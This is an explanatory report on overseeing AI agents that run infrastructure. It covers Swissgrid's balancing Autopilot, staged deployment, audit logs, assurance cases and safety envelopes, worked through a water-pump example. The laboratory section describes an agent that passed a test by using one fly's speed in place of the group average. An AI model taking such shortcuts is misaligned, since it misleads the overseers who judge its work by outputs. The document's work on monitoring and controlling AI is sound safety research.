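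The Autopilot began in May 2024 as a tool that only gave advice. Swissgrid (2026) reports that control-room staff were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took so much time. The company brought in interns to help, which raised the usage rate. The teams then decided to try full automation, and the Autopilot went live in May 2025. Swissgrid seems to have dropped the approval step largely because operators had no time for it, rather than because a trial had shown it was unnecessary. The report of low usage is more believable because companies rarely publicise that their staff ignored a new tool.

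In November 2025, Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025) reported that the Autopilot was making 96% of activations. The average error in the imbalance forecast had fallen from 81 to 51 megawatts, and projected annual costs had fallen from €256 million to €198 million.

Procurement costs fell from 684.5 million francs in 2024 to 462.6 million in 2025, which Swissgrid (2026) attributes mainly to the combination of better procurement and the Autopilot. The projected saving of €58 million would explain only about a quarter of that drop, even if the Autopilot had run all year. Use of the automatic reserve fell by 22% over the first ten months of 2025, but Swissgrid attributes only part of this to the AI. Solar forecasts had also improved, and the Autopilot wasn't running for the first four of those months. The Autopilot probably saves money, but these figures aren't enough to work out how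 much.

The Autopilot acts early on its forecasts, so it sometimes has to correct itself by ordering energy in the opposite direction. These counter-activations rose by about a tenth, which Swissgrid considers a worthwhile trade-off for using less of the expensive reserve. An operator couldn't tell from a list of orders alone whether a reversal was an expected result of acting early or a sign that the forecasts were getting worse. The record would also need to include the forecast, the prices and the imbalance that followed.

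All of that can be recorded as labelled data. The Autopilot consists of a forecasting model and an optimiser, so it has no reasoning trace. A sentence explaining an order would only restate numbers that a program can check.

Swissgrid writes that operators "regularly check and categorise the results". It says its support for staff includes dashboards, joint training and a weekly newsletter with performance updates. Its February article and its project page don't specify how often operators check, what fraction of orders they look at, or whether they work from a log.

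Since January 2026, new prices have encouraged electricity companies to help balance the grid themselves. If the grid is 100 megawatts short and the Autopilot orders that amount, companies might respond to the price by supplying another 60, leaving a surplus of 60 megawatts. Swissgrid expected "fundamental challenges" because its model had learned from two years of data under the old prices. One proposed solution was to train a second model on recent data and use a third to combine their forecasts.

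Approving individual orders would do little to catch this problem. An order for 100 megawatts looks right next to a forecast shortage of 100 megawatts, and a reviewer can find the mistake only by comparing many forecasts with what happened. A weekly review of labelled data suits this comparison well. The pump agent could develop a similar fault if, for example, a large factory changed its working hours.

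### When to remove the approval step

In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (2025), Stewart, Yockey and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory tried to rank uses of AI on the grid by how much caution they need. They considered what would happen if someone attacked the AI or it malfunctioned, and what a utility would risk by doing without it.

| Use of AI | Consequences if the AI goes wrong | Consequences of not using AI |
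|---|---|---|
| Predicting equipment failures | Lowest | Low |
| Finding faults on lines | Moderate to high | High |
| Autonomous control of the grid | Highest | Moderate |

The rankings are the researchers' judgements, and they warn that severity depends on how a utility uses the system. Still, the two columns together give good reason to wait on autonomous control, because it carries the greatest danger and the harm from delaying it is only moderate. Finding faults is a better candidate for early adoption, since a utility without AI may leave people without power for longer or fail to notice a fallen line in wildfire country.

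Stewart and colleagues recommend running a new system for some months in "shadow mode", where it makes suggestions that nobody acts on. They would then have operators approve each suggestion, and let the system act alone only after it has met clear criteria, such as being right 99% of the time. At that accuracy, the pump agent could still make about 115 wrong decisions a day. Most might be trivial, so a utility would do better to set separate limits for harmful and harmless errors.

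Swissgrid's experience shows another problem with the middle stage, which is that the utility learns little from operators' approvals if busy operators ignore the suggestions. Shadow mode avoids this problem because a program can compare the AI's suggestions with what operators did and how the grid responded.

The Idaho researchers also want operators to get at least a short explanation of each action, such as a sentence saying that the AI adjusted a voltage regulator because the voltage at a certain point had exceeded its threshold. An operator can check that voltage in the historian, and a simple template could produce the sentence. The researchers also recommend that experts periodically review the AI's decisions, at least in the early stages. These recommendations are not evidence that utilities follow either practice.

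The researchers took their examples of AI in use from public reports, including vendor material. In one example, Entergy Louisiana reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 minutes of lost power, or about 90 minutes per outage. The researchers first describe a system that predicts transformer failures so that crews can replace the equipment in time, but then attribute the benefits to automatic rerouting of power, so it is unclear how much the AI contributed. The figures are also estimates, since nobody can observe how long a prevented outage would have lasted.

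The EU-funded project AI4REALNET is developing more systematic tests for power grids, railways and air traffic control. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress summary on the EU's research portal, describes 12 scenarios and 62 performance measures. The project works in simulators, where programs imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures, and has drawn up procedures for measuring operators' workload and trust. The summary covers work up to September 2025 and contains no numerical results, so the project has so far produced more methods than findings about oversight. Its simulated failures could be especially useful for testing a tool like GridOptions, because no published test has yet exposed its users to bad advice.

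### What a biology laboratory noticed

Company case reports seldom describe the everyday work of checking an AI agent. Researchers at the institute Data & Society observed this work in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists were testing how well agents could do ordinary research tasks. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) separates oversight into three practices.

| Practice | When it happens | Pump example |
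|---|---|---|
| Steering | Before the agent starts | Limiting speeds to between 25 and 50 Hz |
| Real-time monitoring | While the agent works | Watching the reservoir level as speeds change |
| Post-hoc auditing | After the agent finishes | Reading the afternoon's log in the evening |

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. It passed because its results fell within the permitted range, but the scientists who examined its method found that it had used a single fly to represent all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead scientist called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

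A check of the output alone would have missed this, and the same agent might have failed badly on the next set of flies. A pump agent could make a similar mistake by measuring the flow from one pump and assuming that the other 39 matched it. The total would be right until one of the pumps began to wear out. A log would reveal the shortcut if it recorded which sensors the agent read for each decision.

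A complete record can take too long to read. Passi and Singh cite another study in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents with the names of two cities. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. The messages were readable, but few people would spend that long checking such a short answer.

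The lead scientist had found a quicker check for a different task, in which an agent had to work out when a walking fly's feet were on the ground. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over time. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it didn't, he could see at a glance that something had gone wrong before the agent reached its conclusions.

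The plot also had limits, since checks like this work best against errors their designers anticipated. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The lines would still alternate and the graph would look fine, but each label would describe the wrong moment.

Passi and Singh argue that agent developers focus too much on ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and requests for approval, and too little on helping people understand what the agent is doing. A pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh also worry that organisations will blame users for failures that those users had no realistic chance of preventing.

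The fieldwork took place in a single laboratory, where scientists were looking for agents' mistakes as part of their research. A shift supervisor has other work to do and less time to investigate, so the scientists' problems with long records would probably be worse in a control room.

Their quick check has a good counterpart at the water utility. A reservoir's level has to rise when more water flows in than out, and fall when more flows out than in. A graph of the reported level beside the net flow would let an operator see within seconds that a sensor had stuck at 92% while the reservoir drained. The graph needs only labelled measurements with accurate times, so it would work whether or not the agent gave an explanation.

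## Assurance cases and what a log contributes to them

A graph of reservoir level against net flow can expose a stuck sensor, but it can't show that the pump agent is safe enough to use. Engineers make that judgement with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Many industries call it a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and they have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Engineers start a case when development begins and update it until the system is retired.

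### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For pump 12, the objective might be to keep the pressure in the main below 8 bar. The evidence could be a test in which technicians shut a valve suddenly and measured a peak of 6.9 bar. The argument would explain why that result is enough, perhaps because no other event would raise the pressure as much. The scope would be the pump and pipes that the case covers. Log entries are evidence, so however many there are, the case still needs an argument for what they show.

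Engineers often draw the argument as a tree. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard format called Goal Structuring Notation. Each claim is a box linked to the narrower claims that support it, and every finished branch ends in evidence. Assumptions and claims that still need support each have their own symbol, which makes gaps easy to find.

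### Safety integrity levels and learned software

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety systems that rely on electronics or software. It covers safety functions, which bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there when a specific hazardous event occurs. For example, a switch that stops a pump at 8 bar performs a safety function. The standard has four safety integrity levels. For a function in continuous use, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours on average, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

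Engineers can use the history of many identical relays to estimate how often one will wear out. Software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, so the standard relies on disciplined development, with a written specification and tests against it. A machine-learning model has no full specification, because it gets its behaviour from data. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) warns that the model will be wrong if the data omit important cases. A model that keeps learning in use also moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. Some functional-safety standards forbid AI outright.

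The ISO/IEC document is a technical report, so it describes methods and doesn't set requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI that helps design safety functions. A pump run by an AI agent and protected by an ordinary pressure switch is an example of the second case. This is probably the easiest arrangement to assure, because the switch can meet IEC 61508 even if nobody can explain the agent's decisions.

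A new series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will add requirements. According to DIN, Part 1 covers the same three uses and is meant to accompany existing functional-safety standards. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed in April 2026.

### SACE and AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York have published an assurance method for whole autonomous systems, SACE, and another for their machine-learning components, AMLAS. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) starts with the claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, then argues separately for the system's safety inside and outside the conditions it was designed for. SACE has eight stages.

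| SACE stage | What engineers do | Pump example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Define what the system does alone, and in what conditions | Sets 40 pump speeds in normal demand, but not during a major fire |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Find combinations of situation and decision that could cause harm | Demand peaks, a sensor sticks at 92% and the agent slows the pumps |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Specify how the system must operate to avoid that harm | No reservoir stays below 40% |
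| 4. Safety requirements | Turn the concept into requirements for each part | A float switch takes over within 10 seconds |
| 5. Design | Justify the design against the requirements | The float switch has its own wiring |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Look for dangers that the design introduces | The switch and the agent share a power supply |
| 7. Outside the context | Detect the boundary and keep risk low beyond it | A main bursts and the old controller takes over |
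| 8. Verification | Choose, justify and carry out the checks | Technicians lower the float and time the response |

Engineers can miss a hazard if the first stage isn't detailed enough. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose designers list "walls" in its surroundings without saying what the walls are made of. The robot's laser sensor may not detect a translucent wall. The water utility could make the same mistake by listing "summer demand" without separating an ordinary summer from a drought.

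SACE covers only the work done before a system enters service, and it doesn't address the extra risks of several autonomous systems working together. It also relies on an existing definition of "sufficiently safe", and producing that definition may be the hardest part.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) would apply to a component such as a model that forecasts water demand for the pump agent. Engineers following it first work out which of the system's safety requirements depend on the model, and they can require less of the model if conventional equipment provides a backup. In the second stage, they turn each requirement into something measurable, for instance that the forecast falls more than 15% short of real demand in no more than one hour in 1,000.

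The third stage covers the data for training and testing, and the fourth covers training the model and choosing among candidates. Verification, the fifth stage, must be independent of development and use data that was not used there. Paterson and colleagues recommend including a large share of difficult but realistic cases. In their illustration, a road-sign detector fails its requirement once fog passes 0.5 on a test scale, so the engineers have to show that fog in normal use stays below that level. For the demand model, the equivalent condition might be a heatwave.

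The last stage is deployment, when engineers check that the hardware and surroundings match their assumptions, test the complete system and plan how to monitor it. The 2021 guidance also calls for an "erroneous behaviour log", which engineers use partly to list the errors they expect, so that they can design a response to each. Unexpected errors can still appear in use. Developers who applied AMLAS to a system for diagnosing prostate cancer found, once the system was in use, that it could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the tissue. Nobody had listed this hazard during design, so the developers reopened the hazard analysis.

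AMLAS mainly addresses models that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and Paterson and colleagues say their work is not primarily about large language models. If a language model chose the pump speeds, the utility could use AMLAS for the demand forecast but would have to base most of its safety argument on other equipment.

### The nearest published cases

No complete assurance case for an AI system that controls infrastructure appears to be public, nor does any independent audit of one. Operators may have written cases but kept them private for security or commercial reasons.

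In the best published example, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS, which calls for 34 pieces of safety evidence, to a pedestrian emergency braking system for cars. According to *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review, Borg's team combined the argument with a monitor that detects inputs unlike the training data. Another team has published a complete AMLAS argument for a wildfire alert system, based on the hazards of missing a real fire and reporting a false one. Both publications show how much work a case requires, although neither system runs a utility.

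Railways have come closer to a safety case for AI. The German project safe.trAIn aims to produce one for a driverless regional train. The worked example in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) covers three of the paper's concerns: inaccurate labels, problems with synthetic data and lack of robustness. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues combined a mathematical model of a train's steering system with a program that checks the AI's recognition of signals as it runs. They tested the combination in simulation, which provides useful evidence for a safety case but is not itself a safety case.

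Other industries are still preparing. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), written for the UK's nuclear regulator, sets out stages of deployment and considers a system's autonomy and the consequences of its failure. EPRI plans templates for suppliers and power companies to record evidence about an AI system's risks.

### A case for the forty pumps

For the water utility, the top claim is that the agent does not cause unsafe pressure or loss of supply. The stated setting might be the 40 pumps with their current pipework, working flow meters, and demand within the range of the past five years.

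The two hazards call for opposite responses. Stopping a pump relieves high pressure, but stopping all of them eventually leaves customers without water, so the utility can't rely on a single safe state. Its safety envelope could have three parts:

- The drives refuse speeds outside 25 to 50 Hz and steps of more than 5 Hz.
- A pressure switch stops a pump at 8 bar.
- A float switch in each reservoir takes the pumps away from the agent at 40% and runs them at a fixed speed until the level recovers.

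The switches have their own sensors, so a level sensor stuck at 92% would mislead the agent without affecting the float switch. The float switch also protects against an agent that runs several pumps slightly too slowly all afternoon, which speed limits alone would allow.

Staged testing supports the claim further. The agent would begin in a simulator, then control a real drive connected to a simulated water network, because simulators often represent sensor noise badly. It would next run in shadow mode while the existing controller runs the pumps. It could then take over one small reservoir before the others. The utility should set the criteria for each stage beforehand, so that nobody can relax them after seeing the results.

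The existing controller would remain as the fallback and take over if the agent missed two decisions in a row, if demand left the stated range, or if an operator pressed a button. CISA warns that operators who depend on AI can lose the skills to run equipment manually, so the evidence for the fallback should include regular drills. Monitoring during operation would compare the agent's forecasts with measured demand and check that the assumptions in the assurance case still held.

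| Supporting claim | What the audit trail can support | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The envelope stops dangerous commands | Recorded commands were within the limits, or the envelope refused them | 8 bar and 40% are the right limits, and the switches will work |
| Testing covered the stated setting | Which conditions the agent met and what it did | Its behaviour in conditions it has not yet met |
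| The fallback works | When the old controller took over, and how quickly | It would also work in a power cut that has not yet happened |
| Monitoring detects deterioration | Forecast errors, refusals and alarms over time | Problems that no sensor measures |
| Operators approve exceptions | Who approved which command, and when | The operator understood the command |

The trail must be complete to support the claims in the middle column. It doesn't have to be written in prose, because a program can check limits and approvals from labelled data, and the agent's stated reasons would add little to this case.

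### How much a clean year proves

Suppose the agent runs for a year and the log shows no dangerous failures. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 2.996 ÷ n, or about 3/n

A year has 8,760 hours, so the bound is 0.00034 failures per hour, or one every four months. The agent may be far safer than that, but a year without a failure isn't enough to show it. The table shows how long a failure-free record the utility would need to match each safety integrity level.

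| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Clean hours needed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 300,000 | 34 |
| 2 | 0.000001 | 3 million | 340 |
| 3 | 0.0000001 | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 300 million | 34,000 |

The levels apply to safety functions, so the agent doesn't have to meet a level if the utility claims no safety function for it. But IEC 61508 then doesn't let the utility claim a dangerous failure rate for the agent below level 1's limit, however good its record looks.

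A hundred utilities running the same agent could collect 300,000 hours in about four months, but the pooled result would describe an average utility and might not hold for one with unusually old pipes. If the supplier replaces the model every four months, each version can accumulate only 2,920 hours at a single utility, which gives a bound of about one failure every 40 days. To establish a lower rate, engineers would have to argue that evidence from the old version also applies to the new one.

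The hours are not really independent either. If the agent fails only in severe droughts, and those come one year in ten, the log will be clean in the other nine years however badly the agent fails in the tenth. More entries from ordinary days wouldn't show how it behaves in a drought.

The log may also seem to contain fewer dangerous commands than it does, because everyone will notice a burst main but a dangerous command that happens to do no damage could go unnoticed. With the illustrative figures used earlier for an ordinary log, readers would recognise only about 14% of harmful commands. If they found none in a year, the upper bound on the rate of such commands would be about one every 17 days, rather than the one every four months that would apply if readers recognised them all.

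### Limits that work without a reader

A safety envelope can achieve much more than extra reading, because it checks every command and acts immediately. Suppose that in the clean year the agent never sent a command that would have caused unsafe pressure without the pressure switch. The bound on such commands is then 0.00034 per hour. If the switch fails no more than once in 100 times, the rate at which both fail is at most

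0.00034 × 0.01 = 0.0000034 per hour

or about once in 33 years. The utility would need a century of clean operation to show the same thing from the agent's record alone.

The evidence for the switch is far easier to collect. The 3/n rule also applies to tests, so 300 tests without a failure, or seven or eight on each of 40 pumps, give a 95% upper bound of about 1%. The two bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence, provided the tests resemble real emergencies and the failures are independent. If the agent and the switch shared a pressure sensor, one fault could make both fail, and the multiplication would be wrong.

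The log is still useful here for counting how often the agent needs the envelope. Al-Refai and colleagues found that designers of vehicles and robots use automatic safety filters as a backstop but rarely report how often the AI proposes something unsafe, or how well the filter works in unfamiliar conditions. For the pumps, a rise in dangerous commands from one a month to one a day would make the risk about 30 times as high, even if the switch stopped every one. A utility that logged only the commands that took effect would miss this rise.

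An envelope protects only against hazards that someone has defined. If the agent kept the reservoirs too full for weeks, the water could stand long enough to lose its chlorine while pressure and levels stayed within their limits. Someone reviewing the trends might notice. It therefore makes sense to leave fast, well-understood hazards to the envelope and save people's reading time for slow or unexpected problems.

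### Confirmation bias and independent challenge

People who write an assurance case know the conclusion they want before they start. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias among the main criticisms of the method, along with poor guidance on building arguments and poor treatment of uncertainty. The utility's engineers might count twelve quiet months as evidence of safety and dismiss the one low-level alarm as sensor noise. The developer normally produces the case, so commercial pressure can add to the bias.

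The usual reply is independent challenge, in which someone who didn't build the agent and doesn't gain from its approval tries to show that the case is wrong. AMLAS includes some of this by separating verification from development and calling for an adversarial mindset when choosing test data. SACE marks the points in an argument where engineers must justify their confidence, such as their confidence that they have found all the hazards. For the pumps, a reviewer could write the opposite case, that the agent will cause a loss of supply, and see which evidence rules it out.

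A reviewer's independence alone may not be enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* reports the criticism that a safety case can give false assurance because it is hard to review effectively. A reviewer who sees only the evidence the developer chose can also inherit the developer's bias, which is why the broader set of transcripts was so important to the investigators at OpenAI.

A complete audit trail helps with this problem by letting the reviewer choose which days to examine. The utility could also let the reviewer inject faults without warning the engineers, and require an answer to each of the reviewer's objections before the agent moves to the next stage of testing. With these measures, independent challenge answers the objection fairly well, though a reviewer with the same training as the engineers may still overlook the same hazard.

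### Gaps across critical systems

Al-Refai and colleagues surveyed AI agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks. They assessed safety, robustness, transparency, accountability and security, and found that no applied system was strong in more than two or three of these. Of the 14 works on power systems that they rated, some of which were reviews or roadmaps, one was rated strong for safety and another for auditability. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements, but a few borderline scores are unlikely to explain the pattern.

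Most of the evidence for safety comes from tests of whether an agent's proposals are feasible. These tests don't prove that the agent can never take an unsafe step on the way to a feasible result. Robustness tests are also narrow. They often use standard test grids or historical records, and include little on corrupted readings, failed tools or long periods of operation. In rare events, GAIA, a language model that advised grid dispatchers, could give correct recommendations too late or with too little urgency. A log that marked each recommendation only as right or wrong would not show this fault.

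Accountability has similar gaps. Several power-system agents record their plans or tool calls, but the papers rarely specify who is responsible for an action, how to log an operator's override or how to store the chain of approvals. Most of the papers also show the agent's reasoning without testing whether seeing it improves operators' decisions. A visible explanation is therefore weak evidence that people can oversee the agent.

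In their survey, Al-Refai and colleagues favour bounded autonomy, in which an AI agent proposes actions but conventional software or equipment checks them and can block them. They found this arrangement in the most credible systems in all four fields. It fits the pump case well because most of the safety argument there depends on switches and a conventional controller.

The aviation and car industries use graded assurance levels that require more evidence when a failure would be more severe. AI agents have no shared equivalent, so test results for a grid agent and a drone planner can't be compared on a common scale. A utility can order a pressure switch certified to safety integrity level 2, but it has no such grade to ask for when it buys an AI agent to control pumps.
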